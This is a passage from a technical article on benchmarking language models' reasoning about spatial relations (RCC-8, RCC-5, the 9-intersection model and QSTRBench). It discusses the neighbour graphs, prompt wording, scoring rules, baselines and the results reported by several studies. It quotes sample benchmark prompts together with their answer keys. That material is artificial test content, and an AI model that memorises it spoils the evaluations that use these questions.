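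One of the four measures is the area that belongs to one region but not the other. The first half of the argument fails under this measure because a speck of x can appear in the middle of y and grow, changing the area of x only slightly at first. The relation then goes directly from DC to PO.

The usual measure, the Hausdorff distance, breaks the second half. It is the greatest distance from any point of either region to the nearest point of the other:

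d(A,B) = max(greatest distance from a point of A to B, greatest distance from a point of B to A)

Two thin ribbons can snake side by side across a rectangle without touching. As their folds get tighter, every point of the rectangle comes closer to both ribbons, so each ribbon approaches the full rectangle in Hausdorff distance. In the limit both regions are the rectangle, and the relation has changed directly from DC to EQ. Davis compares this to two marching bands whose winding lines tighten until both fill the same field.

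The dual-Hausdorff distance prevents this by also measuring the distance between the areas outside the two regions and taking the larger result. The gaps between the folds lie outside the ribbon, and those near the centre of the rectangle are far from anything outside the rectangle, so the ribbon no longer counts as close to the rectangle. With this measure, Davis obtained exactly the 11 edges. The fourth measure, based on how far a rubber sheet must stretch to carry one shape onto the other, gave the same graph.

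The 11 edges are also a minimum. According to Davis, Galton observed that they appear under any definition of continuous change that includes gradual movement, rotation and resizing. An evaluator who allows these changes can therefore argue for adding edges but not for removing any, and there is little reason to add any for ordinary solid objects.

Galton also gave each edge a direction. One relation dominates another if it can hold at a single instant and the other can hold from then on. EC dominates DC and PO, because contact can last only an instant. EQ dominates all five of its neighbours. Of the 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs, 11 are permitted. Davis's 2012 chapter reports that Shyamanta Hazarika and Cohn used a theorem prover to show that the other 45 are impossible, starting from a definition of continuity based on connection.

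Cohn and Blackwell also used dominance for a finer calculus, RCC-22, which is based on convex hulls. They found no published neighbours for it, so they wrote a program to work them out. The program lets several parts of a relation, such as contact and position relative to a hull, change at once only if the direction of dominance is the same in each.

### Topological distance gives a different graph

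*Reasoning about gradual changes of topological relationships* (Egenhofer and Al-Taha, 1992) instead starts from the 9-intersection model, which represents each relation as a 3×3 grid. The topological distance between two relations is the number of cells in which their grids differ, so "disjoint" and "meet" have a distance of 1. The resulting graph has eight edges and lacks the equivalents of EQ–PO, EQ–NTPP and EQ–NTPPi.

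The missing edges join relations that are close in terms of movement but not in terms of cells. "Equal" and "overlap" differ in six of the nine cells, but sliding one of two equal regions even slightly makes them overlap. Dube and Hall note that Egenhofer and Al-Taha themselves found changes between relations that were not at the minimum distance.

Cohn and Blackwell include this model in QSTRBench, their 2026 benchmark, but the answer key does not match the prompt. The prompt defines the closest relations to R as those with the smallest non-zero distance from R. Measuring that distance by counting cells gives the answers in the second column below, while the answer key follows the eight-edge graph.

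| Relation | Closest by the prompt's rule (distance) | Key |
|---|---|---|
| disjoint | meet (1) | meet |
| meet | disjoint (1) | disjoint, overlap |
| overlap | meet, coveredBy, covers (3) | meet, coveredBy, covers |
| coveredBy | inside (1) | inside, overlap, equal |
| inside | coveredBy (1) | coveredBy |
| covers | contains (1) | contains, overlap, equal |
| contains | covers (1) | covers |
| equal | coveredBy, covers (3) | coveredBy, covers |

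The two columns differ for "meet", "coveredBy" and "covers". These are the three neighbour questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort, got wrong in all three runs. For "meet" it left out "overlap", and for "coveredBy" it left out "overlap" and "equal", so both answers followed the prompt's rule. Accepting these six answers would halve the model's errors on the 9-intersection questions, from 12 to 6. The difference between the columns therefore explains much of why the model made about as many neighbour mistakes here as in RCC-8, which surprised Cohn and Blackwell because comparing two grids takes no spatial reasoning.

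The fix is to count two relations as neighbours if either is among the closest to the other. "Meet" is then a neighbour of "overlap" because it is one of the relations closest to "overlap", even though "disjoint" is closer to "meet" than "overlap" is. This rule produces all eight edges.

### Matching the prompt to the key

For RCC-8, QSTRBench asks which relations might come next if the regions were to "continuously deform or translate". Translation gives the first six edges in the table and PO–EQ. The other four depend on what "deform" means. If it includes growing and shrinking, all 11 edges in the answer key follow. A reader who takes it to mean bending or reshaping a region of fixed size would get only seven edges and be marked wrong on EQ and all four proper-part relations. Cohn's 2023 question was clearer because it mentioned changes of "shape or size".

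The prompt also says the next relation must be obtained "immediately", and the same sentence explains that this means no other relation needs to hold in between. Without that explanation, a strict reading of "immediately" would leave PO with no neighbours, since any overlap lasts for some time before it ends.

A prompt for the 11-edge key should therefore state that both regions may continuously move, change shape, and grow or shrink, and that a neighbour is any relation that can directly follow the current one. If the test is about rigid objects, the prompt should say so and the key should have seven edges. Otherwise, an answer marked wrong may only reflect different assumptions about which changes are allowed. For example, when GPT-5.2 left EQ out of the neighbours of PO, its answer matched the topological-distance graph.

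### A check on composition answers

The neighbour graph also provides a quick check on compositions. Davis credits Cohn with observing that the relations in any composition cell form a connected part of the graph, so any two of them are linked by a path that stays within the cell. For example, TPP ∘ EC is {DC, EC}, and DC and EC are neighbours. Every cell in the two tables above passes this check, though Davis left open why the cells are always connected.

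An answer of {DC, PO} must therefore be wrong whatever the question, because EC is missing. The check rules out the 155 of 255 non-empty sets of RCC-8 relations that are not connected, but only 8 of the 31 sets for RCC-5. Passing it is little evidence that an answer is correct in either calculus. For example, ChatGPT-4's answer of {DC, EC} for DC ∘ DC is connected but omits six relations.

The disagreement about EQ doesn't affect this check. Apart from EQ ∘ EQ, every RCC-8 cell that contains EQ also contains PO, TPP and TPPi, so the cell stays connected whether the graph has 11, 8 or 7 edges.

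## How to ask the questions and score the answers

Once the answer keys are ready, an evaluator still has to choose how to word the prompt, how a program will parse the replies, and how to score them. These choices can change the same model's score by more than ten points.

### The prompt

Cohn and Blackwell built every prompt in QSTRBench from a one-sentence role for the model, a description of the calculus, a required answer format and the question. They added a note to the composition and neighbour prompts that several relations may be possible, and they defined "neighbour" in the neighbour prompts.

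A prompt along these lines could open as follows for all three kinds of question:

> The regions below are solid, non-empty areas of the plane, including their boundaries. They may have holes or several parts. Exactly one of these eight relations holds between any two regions x and y.
>
> DC(x,y): x and y have no point in common.
> EC(x,y): x and y have boundary points in common but no interior points.
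> PO(x,y): x and y have interior points in common, and neither is part of the other.
> TPP(x,y): x is part of y, differs from y, and reaches y's boundary.
> NTPP(x,y): x is part of y, differs from y, and does not reach y's boundary.
> TPPi(x,y): the same as TPP(y,x).
> NTPPi(x,y): the same as NTPP(y,x).
> EQ(x,y): x and y are the same region.

The question and the answer format come next:

- **Converse:** "TPP(x,y) holds. Which relation does y have to x? Put your answer on the last line, after the word ANSWER, in the form R(y,x)." The key is TPPi.
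- **Composition:** "TPP(x,y) and EC(y,z) hold. Which relations could x have to z? There may be one or several, so list them all. Put your answer on the last line, after the word ANSWER, in the form R(x,z), with semicolons between relations." The key is DC and EC.
- **Neighbours:** "EC(x,y) holds. Both regions may continuously move, change shape, and grow or shrink. Which relations between x and y could come directly after EC, with no other relation in between? There may be one or several, so list them all. Put your answer on the last line, after the word ANSWER, in the form R(x,y), with semicolons between relations." The key is DC and PO.

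Every composition and neighbour prompt should include the reminder that there may be several answers. If the reminder appeared only where the key has two or more relations, its absence would reveal that the answer is a single relation.

Each question should go into a fresh session. In one long conversation, a model that had already answered TPP ∘ EC could derive EC ∘ TPPi by taking converses, and an early mistake could spread the same way. The evaluator shouldn't comment on the answers. In the 2023 test, Cohn never told ChatGPT-4 whether it was right, and published the conversations so that others could check them.

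When Cohn and Blackwell gave OpenAI's o1 the RCC-8 questions in many different styles, accuracy was similar for most of them. But it was only 0.65 when the definitions were written as LaTeX source code, although the same formulas in ordinary logical symbols caused no such drop. It was 0.71 when the relation names were full words placed between the regions, as in "x disconnected y". Across all the calculi they tested this way, changing the names from symbols to words also changed which questions o1 got wrong, even where the total stayed about the same. Results for two models are therefore comparable only if both models got the same prompt.

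Evaluators also have to decide how much help the prompt should give. In 2024, Cohn and Blackwell kept their prompts simple because they wanted to test the models, not to find the wording that produced the best performance. Gardelakos, Kyriakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Reason about Spatial Relations?*, added "No yapping" to their questions about compass directions because it made the answers more precise. That is fairly safe for a reasoning model, which is trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. But if a model does its working in the visible reply, the instruction may keep it from doing any, so it's better to ask for brevity only in the last line.

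### Reading the reply

The marker before the final answer lets a program find it with a text search, so relations that the model mentions in its working aren't counted as answers. Replies can still go wrong for reasons that have little to do with the composition table, and published studies differ in how they treat these errors.

**Reversed regions.** A model may describe z in relation to x when the question asks about x in relation to z. In the 2024 study, 288 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1,470 composition answers, almost a fifth, contained at least one reversed relation. Cohn and Blackwell converted these to the requested order instead of rejecting them, so TPPi(z,x) counted as TPP(x,z), and DC(z,x) as DC(x,z).

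They called this rule generous, but it can lower a model's score. In one reply about DC ∘ DC, Claude correctly wrote that all eight relations were possible, but its final list included TPPi(z,x) and NTPPi(z,x) alongside TPP(x,z) and NTPP(x,z). After translation, the first two duplicated the other two. This left six different relations and a score of 6/8 = 0.75, whereas matching names alone would have given full marks.

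The 2026 prompts ask for only a list of relations. If a reply is "TPPi", a program can't tell whether it describes x in relation to z or z in relation to x. Requiring the full form, TPPi(x,z), removes the ambiguity.

**Invalid relations.** Some replies contain relation names that don't exist. In QSTRBench, OpenAI's o4-mini answered TPPPi once and NTPPPi once, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 answered TTPi once. Cohn and Blackwell suspect that the cause is how text is split into tokens, the fragments that a model reads and writes. DC is one token for recent OpenAI models, whereas NTPP is three. Other replies use a real relation name for the wrong regions, such as EC(x,y) when the question is about x and z.

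Under strict scoring, an answer must match the key exactly, so any answer with an invalid relation name is wrong. With partial credit, the scoring program can either drop the invalid name or count it as an extra relation. If the key is {DC, EC} and the answer is {DC, EC, TPPPi}, dropping the name gives a Jaccard index of 1 and counting it gives 2/3. Counting it is safer, because dropping or repairing names requires guessing the intended answer.

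**Token limits.** A model that reaches its output limit may stop before it answers. Anthropic's API requires a limit, which Cohn and Blackwell set to 512 tokens in 2024. That is enough for a short explanation but not for a long chain of reasoning. The problem can also occur with much higher limits. When Gardelakos and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it ran past 65,536 tokens on some RCC-8 questions and returned nothing. The researchers counted each of these replies as an empty set, which scores zero. The model's mean Jaccard index was 88.55%, compared with 97.21% on a version of the questions with disguised names, where it stayed within the limit.

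When a Gemini model hit its limit during the 2026 tests, Cohn and Blackwell submitted the question again and got an answer. In the other study, the same failure scored zero. Both rules are defensible, since an empty reply fails the user but isn't a mistake about regions. However, a retry gives the model an extra chance on the questions that are hardest for it, so an evaluator should fix the number of retries in advance and report how many replies hit the limit.

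### Four ways to score one answer

Take TPP ∘ EC, whose key is {DC, EC}, and suppose the model answers only DC.

**Strict accuracy** gives 1 if the answer and the key are the same set and 0 otherwise. The answer DC scores 0.

**The Jaccard index** divides the number of relations that the answer and the key share by the number that occur in either:

J = |answer ∩ key| / |answer ∪ key|

DC is in both sets, and two relations occur in at least one of them, so the score is 1/2.

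**Relation-by-relation scoring** treats the question as eight yes-or-no decisions, one for each base relation. The model correctly included DC and correctly left out six others, but it wrongly left out EC, so it scores 7/8.

**Distance on the neighbour graph** counts the steps between a wrong relation and a right one. Cohn and Blackwell suggested it in 2024, with the example that if DC is the only right answer, EC would get a smaller penalty than PO, because EC is one step from DC and PO is two. Their suggestion doesn't specify how to compare sets of relations. One simple way is to count the steps from each relation found in only one set to the nearest relation in the other set, then add up the counts. If the right answer is the set {DC, EC} and the system answers only DC, the distance is 1, because the missing EC is one step from DC.

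The table compares other answers to the same question, using the 11-edge graph for the distances.

| Answer | Strict | Jaccard | Relation by relation | Distance (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC, EC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DC | 0 | 1/2 | 7/8 | 1 |
| DC, EC, PO | 0 | 2/3 | 7/8 | 1 |
| DC, EC, NTPP | 0 | 2/3 | 7/8 | 3 |
| PO | 0 | 0 | 5/8 | 4 |
| all eight | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 13 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | undefined |

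Scoring each of the eight RCC-8 relations separately gives credit to wrong answers. If the answer key contains two relations and PO is not one of them, a reply of PO alone scores 5/8 and an empty reply scores 6/8. Most relations are absent from most keys, so a model earns marks just by leaving them out.

Distance is the only rule that scores an extra PO differently from an extra NTPP. It works most naturally when each question has one right answer. *Evaluating Intrinsic Geospatial Topological Reasoning in LLMs* (Xie, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) asked such questions about US states and time zones, and reported the average distance in steps alongside accuracy. Without definitions in the prompt, GPT-4.1 was right slightly less often than Claude Sonnet 4 (46.3% of questions against 47.5%), but its answers were closer to the key on average (0.613 steps against 0.738).

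Distance is a flawed measure of error because it depends on the choice of graph. Answering NTPP for NTPPi is a two-step mistake on the 11-edge graph, where EQ connects them, and a four-step mistake on the eight-edge graph that comes from the 9-intersection model. A mistake can also be serious even when the distance is short. DC and EC are neighbours, but confusing them gives the wrong answer to whether two countries share a border.

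### Partial credit or strict scoring

Partial credit is most useful when models are weak. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 34.9% of the 2024 composition questions completely right, but its mean Jaccard index was 0.69, so many of its wrong answers contained much of the correct answer. Strict scoring would give those answers zero, the same as completely wrong ones. It also produces low scores on questions that require many decisions, even when a model gets most of the decisions right. If a model judged each of the eight relations correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole set right only 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

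Cohn and Blackwell stopped using the Jaccard index in 2026 because they had come to think it "too generous". They argue that a language model meant to replace a symbolic solver should meet the solver's standard of 100%.

The argument is convincing for that use, because a program that applies the composition table repeatedly can turn one missing relation into a false conclusion many steps later, and an average of 0.95 doesn't show where relations are missing. The argument is less convincing if the aim is to find out whether a model has a partial grasp of the relations, or whether a new version has improved.

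The Jaccard index is also an imperfect measure of usefulness because it treats missing and extra relations alike, although missing ones do more harm in a solver's table. Separate counts of each, which QSTRBench includes, show the difference. All these scores can be calculated from the same saved replies, so strict accuracy can be the main result, with the Jaccard index and the two counts beside it.

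### What guessing scores

A score means little until we know what a model could get without any reasoning. For strict scoring, Cohn and Blackwell assume that a guesser picks one of the n base relations at random for a converse question, and one of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of relations for a composition or neighbour question. RCC-8 has 8 questions of the first kind and 72 of the second, and RCC-5 has 5 and 30:

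RCC-8: (8 × 1/8 + 72 × 1/255) / 80 ≈ 1.6%

RCC-5: (5 × 1/5 + 30 × 1/31) / 35 ≈ 5.6%

Random guessing is a weak baseline, however. Answering DC to all 80 RCC-8 questions gets nine right (the converse of DC and the eight compositions whose only possible relation is DC), which is 11.3%, or seven times the guess rate. The table gives similar baselines for the other rules.

| Rule and questions | Random answers | The same answer every time |
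|---|---|---|
| Strict, 80 RCC-8 questions | 1.6% | 11.3% (DC) |
| Strict, 35 RCC-5 questions | 5.6% | 14.3% (DR) |
| Jaccard, 49 RCC-8 compositions without EQ | 0.30 | 0.45 (all eight), 0.48 (all except EQ) |
| Jaccard, all 64 RCC-8 compositions | 0.26 | 0.38 (all eight), 0.40 (all except EQ) |
| Relation by relation, 49 RCC-8 compositions without EQ | 50% | 55% (nothing), 61% (DC, EC, PO) |

Always answering with all eight relations gives an average Jaccard score of about 0.45. That answer scores k/8 against a key with k relations, and the 49 keys contain 178 relations in total, so the average is 178/392. Cohn and Blackwell compared their models with random sets, for which they reported an average of about 0.31 (the exact value is 0.302), and every model beat that score when given the standard relation names. But Llama 3 70B, at 0.43, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 0.33, scored lower than a program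 that always lists all eight relations. GPT-4o, at 0.47, scored lower than one that always lists every relation except EQ.

Relation-by-relation scores need even more care, because a fixed answer can score above half. Marking every relation absent is right 392 − 178 = 214 times out of 392, or 55%. Always answering DC, EC and PO, the three most common relations, raises this to 61%. In 2023, Cohn reported a score of this kind for ChatGPT-4 of 71.94%, only about 11 points higher than that fixed answer.

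A system can also answer many of the questions correctly with a few simple rules. Repeating the given relation as its own converse is right for half the RCC-8 relations and for three of the five RCC-5 relations (DR, PO and EQ), although the QSTRBench paper puts the RCC-5 figure at two. A program that knew all the converses, and knew that composing a relation with EQ leaves it unchanged, would get 8 + 15 = 23 of the 80 RCC-8 questions right, or 29%. For RCC-5 it would get 5 + 9 = 14 of 35, or 40%. A strict score near these figures may reflect only that knowledge.

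The questions with EQ also make studies harder to compare. The 2024 study left them out, while Gardelakos and colleagues asked about all 64 compositions. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered the 15 extra questions correctly, its average would have risen from 0.69 to 0.76 with no change in its answers to the other 49.

### Repeats, and why temperature zero isn't enough

The same model can give different answers to the same question because it generates text by sampling one token at a time from candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it samples an unlikely token. At temperature zero, it should always take the most probable one. Another setting, the seed, fixes the sequence of random numbers used for sampling.

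These settings reduce variation but don't always remove it. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, asked six models about compass directions and found no combination of settings that made all of them repeat their answers exactly. They suggest this is because large services split the work among many processors, which finish in varying order, and because different machines round numbers slightly differently. A tiny numerical difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then change too. With a fixed seed, only a small version of Llama 3, which they ran on a single Mac, always gave the same answers.

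Some models don't offer these settings. Gardelakos and colleagues couldn't set the temperature for OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini. They could set it to zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet only by switching off extended thinking, which was the ability they wanted to measure.

The settings and the service hosting the model can change the average score as well as the variation. In one of the compass tests by Blackwell and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average rose from 0.55 to 0.59 when they set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed. In another, the same version of the model averaged 0.833 through Microsoft's service and 0.840 through OpenAI's, over 90 runs each. The difference is small, but chance would not easily explain it. An evaluator should therefore record the exact model version, the service, the settings and the date.

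The remedy for variation is to run the whole test several times and report how far the score moves. Blackwell and colleagues recommend a prediction interval, which estimates where the average of a future set of runs will fall:

x̄ ± t · s · √(1/n + 1/n′)

Here x̄ is the mean and s the standard deviation of the scores from n runs, and n′ is the number of future runs. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and is larger when n is small. In this case n′ equals n, because the aim is to predict the result of repeating the whole experiment.

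For example, GPT-5 got 74, 75 and 77 of the 80 RCC-8 questions in QSTRBench right in three runs, for an average of 94.2% and a standard deviation (s) of 1.9 percentage points. For three runs and a 95% interval, t is 4.30, and the half-width is 4.30 × 1.9 × √(2/3) ≈ 6.7 points. Another three runs should average between 87.5% and 100%. (The formula gives an upper end of 100.9% because it is only approximate so close to the maximum.) With ten runs and the same standard deviation, the half-width would be about 1.9 points.

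A confidence interval is narrower than a prediction interval because it estimates the model's true average, not the result of the next experiment. For GPT-5, it would be plus or minus 4.7 points. The two are easy to confuse when comparing studies, because the 2024 study gives confidence intervals from 30 runs, while the 2026 study gives prediction intervals, usually from three runs where repeats were affordable.

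Blackwell and colleagues found that three runs at temperature zero with a fixed seed were usually enough to narrow the interval to a full width of one percentage point. This may not hold for RCC-8, because their larger test had 5,760 questions, and chance variations cancel out better in a test that long than in one with 80. GPT-5's interval is about 13 points wide. Gardelakos and colleagues repeated their RCC-8 test until the interval was about 3–6 points wide, which took more runs for some models than for others.

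Intervals of this kind don't cover the effect of different wording, since every run uses the same prompts. An average can also hide answers that change between runs. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort averaged 95% on RCC-5, but it answered only 91% of the questions correctly in all three runs. Someone who plans to ask each question once may care more about the second figure.

### How averaging changes the total

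Cohn and Blackwell report micro-averages, in which every question counts equally. Of the 80 RCC-8 questions, 64 are compositions, so composition has 80% of the weight, and the converse and neighbour tasks have 10% each. A macro-average is the mean of the three task scores, so each task counts for a third.

The number of mistakes can vary widely between question types. Over its three RCC-8 runs, GPT-5 made 14 mistakes, 13 on neighbour questions and one on a composition question.

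| Task | Right answers in three runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Converse | 24 of 24 | 100% |
| Composition | 191 of 192 | 99.5% |
| Neighbours | 11 of 24 | 45.8% |
| Micro-average | 226 of 240 | 94.2% |
| Macro-average | | 81.8% |

The micro-average is the better guide to how many of the 80 questions the model will get right, while the macro-average shows that something is wrong with one of the tasks. The three separate scores are more informative than either average. Some of the 13 neighbour mistakes may also come from a different reading of "deform".

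The same issue arises when a benchmark combines several calculi. Two of the nine in QSTRBench, RCC-22 and a calculus of time intervals called INDU, supply 1,203 of its 1,806 questions, or two thirds. RCC-8 and RCC-5 together supply 115, about 6%. A model could fail every RCC-8 and RCC-5 question and still score 93% overall, so a claim about either calculus has to be based on the score for that calculus alone.

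## What language models have scored, 2023 to 2026

Four studies from 2023 to 2026 tested language models on RCC-8 questions, and the best score in each ranged from 69% to more than 99%. These scores can't be read as a trend because the studies used different questions and scoring rules. The table shows each study's best RCC-8 score beside the score a program would get under the same rule by giving the same answer to every question.

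| Year | Best model | RCC-8 questions | Scoring rule | Score | Fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ChatGPT-4 (the only one) | 49 compositions | relation by relation | 71.94% | 61% (DC, EC, PO) |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 compositions | Jaccard | 0.69 | 0.48 (all except EQ) |
| 2025 | o3 | 64 compositions | Jaccard | 0.996 | 0.40 (all except EQ) |
| 2026 | GPT-5 | 64 compositions, 8 converses, 8 neighbours | strict | 94.2% | 11.3% (DC) |

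The 2026 score is lower than the 2025 one because the later test included neighbour questions and gave no partial credit.

### ChatGPT-4 in 2023

Cohn asked ChatGPT-4 for the 49 compositions that don't involve EQ, one at a time in a single conversation. It gave exactly the right set of possible relations for 11 of them (22%). Always answering DC would get six right. If each of the eight relations is scored separately for each composition, ChatGPT-4 made 282 of 392 decisions correctly, which gives the 71.94% in the table.

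That percentage is approximate, because the tally behind it implies 134 relations in the key instead of 178. The tally for a second run, with disguised relation names, implies 167 (95 given and 72 missed). Both runs used the same key, so the totals should match. The first total is 44 relations too low, which is 11% of the 392 decisions and more than the five-point gap between the two runs' scores. The count of 11 correct sets is probably more reliable, because it needs only one yes-or-no judgement per cell.

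For the neighbour questions, Cohn scored each ordered pair of relations separately. ChatGPT-4 added three false links and left out two true ones, so it got 51 of the 56 pairs right (91%). Because most pairs aren't neighbours, always answering "no" would get 34 right (61%). ChatGPT-4's five mistakes were spread over the answers for four relations, so strict scoring, which requires a relation's whole set of neighbours to be correct, would give it four out of eight (50%).

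### Six models in 2024

A year later, Cohn and Blackwell gave the same 49 compositions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked each question 30 times, for 1,470 answers per model, and scored the answers with the Jaccard index.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest mean score, 0.69, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest, 0.33. A program that always lists all eight relations scores 0.45, so Claude's score was a little under halfway between that baseline and a perfect score.

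The study also tested neighbours and agreement with the relations people prefer. According to a summary by Gardelakos and colleagues, the models did not perform well on any of the three tasks. They add that this is unsurprising for the composition table, which people might also find difficult.

### Seven reasoning models in 2025

Gardelakos and colleagues reused the 2024 prompt template with seven reasoning models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with its extended thinking switched on), and three from OpenAI, namely o1, o3 and o4-mini. They asked for all 64 compositions, at least three times per model, and again used the Jaccard index. The paper's RCC-8 section gives these means:

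| Model | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| o3 | 99.57% |
| Grok 3 mini | 98.21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.55% |

(The introduction and conclusion give o3 99.66% on RCC-8, but in the results that is its score on compass directions.)

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest of the seven models, partly because it ran out of tokens on some questions and returned nothing. It still scored well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.69, the best result in the 2024 study. The 15 extra questions with EQ can't explain the difference, since perfect answers to them would have raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only to 0.76.

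The mean of 99.57% for o3 implies a strict accuracy of at least 96.9%. Over three runs of 64 questions, or 192 answers, o3 lost about 0.83 points in total. Each wrong answer loses at least 1/8 of a point, because the answer and the key together contain at most eight different relations. So o3 got at most six answers wrong.

The study's counts for single relations are less useful. For example, DC is possible in 31 of the 64 cells, so over three runs a model could correctly include it at most 93 times and correctly leave it out at most 99 times. The paper reports that o3 correctly included DC 93 times but correctly left it out 1,443 times.

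Gardelakos and colleagues also note that their models wrongly added no relation more than 35 times and wrongly omitted none more than 25 times, whereas the 2024 study has three-digit counts. The 2024 counts cover 30 runs, however, which makes the improvement look larger than it is, so the Jaccard means are a better comparison.

### QSTRBench in 2026

QSTRBench, released in May 2026, is the broadest of the four tests. It covers RCC-5, RCC-8, RCC-22, the 9-intersection model, two calculi of directions and three of time. These nine calculi have 102 base relations in total. Cohn and Blackwell asked one converse question and one neighbour question about each relation, plus 1,602 composition questions, for a total of 1,806.

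The 32 models range from Gemma 3 1B, which has a billion parameters and runs on an ordinary computer, to the largest commercial systems. Cohn and Blackwell tested GPT-5.2 at two levels of reasoning effort, so there are 33 sets of results. They ran some models three times and others only once, and they call the single-run results indicative.

GPT-5.2 at high effort scored highest overall, with 1,659, 1,666 and 1,663 correct answers in three runs, or 92%. GPT-5 scored 90%, and GPT-5.2 at its default effort scored 89%. DeepSeek-R1, at 72%, was the only model in the top ten with openly available weights. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6%.

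Every model beat the guess rate for the whole benchmark, but that rate is only about 0.7%. A program using only the converses and the rule that composing a relation with equality leaves it unchanged would get 297 of the 1,806 questions right, or 16%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored well below that.

### RCC-5, RCC-8 and RCC-22

For the three versions of RCC, scores fell as the number of relations rose.

| | RCC-5 | RCC-8 | RCC-22 |
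|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 35 | 80 | 528 |
| Guess rate | 5.6% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Best reported result | 35 (o3) | 74, 75 and 77 (GPT-5) | 415 (Grok 4) |
| GPT-5.2 at high effort | 95% | about 95% | 78% |
| Result sets with every converse right, of 33 | 31 | 25 | 9 |

On RCC-5, only o3 got all 35 questions right. Four models, including o3, got every neighbour question right, and three got every composition question right. The perfect score probably comes from a single run, because Cohn and Blackwell average error counts over repeats and the counts for o3 are all whole numbers. On a test this short, a model that is right 97% of the time would get a perfect score in about one run out of three.

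The test is also too short to rank models with similar scores. GPT-5.2 averaged 96% at default effort and 95% at high effort, a difference of about one answer in 105. Cohn and Blackwell also report that the share of questions it got right in all three runs fell from 97% at default effort to 91% at high effort. The 97% and the 96% average can't both be correct, because an average can't be lower than the share of questions answered correctly every time.

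**RCC-8.** No model got all 80 questions right. Cohn and Blackwell name GPT-5 as the best, with 14 mistakes in three runs. But in comparing RCC-8 with the 9-intersection model, they report one wrong composition and 11 wrong neighbour answers for GPT-5.2 at high effort. If GPT-5.2 missed no converses, it made 12 mistakes, slightly fewer than GPT-5. A difference of two answers out of 240 is too small to show which model is better.

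GPT-5's only composition mistake was on TPPi ∘ NTPP. The paper describes the answer as "missing the TPPi relation", but the composition table lists only {PO, TPP, NTPP} for that cell. TPPi is impossible because the given relations put y inside x, touching its edge, and strictly inside z. If z were part of x, y would be strictly inside x and couldn't touch its edge.

The missing relation may have been TPP, or the question may have been TPPi ∘ TPP, whose cell does contain TPPi. A mistake in the answer key is less likely, because GPT-5 matched the key on this question in its other two runs. The score is 191 of 192 compositions in each case, and the saved replies published by Cohn and Blackwell would show which explanation is correct.

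On RCC-22, which takes convex hulls into account, Grok 4 got 415 of the 528 questions right (79%). GPT-5.2 at high effort got 407, 415 and 408 right in three runs, but it got only 67% of the questions right in all three.

The neighbour questions were particularly hard for GPT-5.2, which got 11 of 66 right over the three runs. Cohn and Blackwell worked out the answer key for these questions themselves, so there is no earlier list to check it against. But most of the lost marks came from compositions, where GPT-5.2 got roughly four in five right, compared with nearly all in RCC-8.

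About a quarter of the composition mistakes came from 24 cells that GPT-5.2 got wrong every time. The model may misunderstand a relation, but the answer key or the definitions could also be faulty, so these cells are worth checking with actual shapes.

GPT-5.2 at high effort got 98% of questions right on INDU, a calculus of time intervals with 25 relations, so the number of relations doesn't by itself explain the difficulty of RCC-22. Cohn and Blackwell note that RCC-22 is not widely documented, whereas some papers that cite INDU describe it explicitly. The subject matter probably plays a part too. A model can solve an INDU question by comparing the endpoints and lengths of intervals, but for RCC-22 it must work out how regions with dents and hollows can fit together.

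Accuracy rose when Cohn and Blackwell converted GPT-5.2's RCC-22 answers to RCC-8 by merging relations, so some of the mistakes concerned only the regions' convex hulls. Merging its RCC-8 answers into RCC-5 brought no such improvement. Most of its RCC-8 mistakes were on neighbour questions, and at least one, leaving EQ out of the neighbours of PO, is also a mistake in RCC-5.

### Progress under one scoring rule

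Strict accuracy on the 49 compositions without EQ is the one measure that can be worked out for all four studies.

| Model | Year of study | Sets exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 2023 | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 34.9% of 1,470 |
| o3 | 2025 | at least 141 of 147 (96%) |
| GPT-5 | 2026 | 146 of 147 (99%) |

The improvement is far too large for differences in wording to explain, although the test conditions favoured the later models. ChatGPT-4 answered in one long conversation, where an early mistake could affect later answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a limit of 512 tokens per reply. In the 2025 study, o3 averaged 3,535 reasoning tokens per question on compass directions, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,280.

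Scores on neighbour questions have not improved comparably and have stayed close to half. ChatGPT-4 got four of the eight RCC-8 neighbour sets exactly right in 2023. In QSTRBench, GPT-5 got 11 of 24 right over three runs, and GPT-5.2 at high effort got 13 of 24.

The ambiguous word "deform" in the 2026 prompt may be part of the reason. A fair test of progress would give a current model the clearer 2023 wording.

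OpenAI's models improved from 6% correct on the whole of QSTRBench (GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 version) to 92% (GPT-5.2 at high effort, December 2025).

The newest model in QSTRBench is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the benchmark's scores may understate what current models can do. Blackwell and Cohn (2026) report in *RCC-8 as a Benchmark for Diagrammatic Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* that state-of-the-art language models answer RCC-8 composition questions "remarkably well". They find little sign that prompting the models to reason with diagrams helps.

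### The effect of reasoning effort

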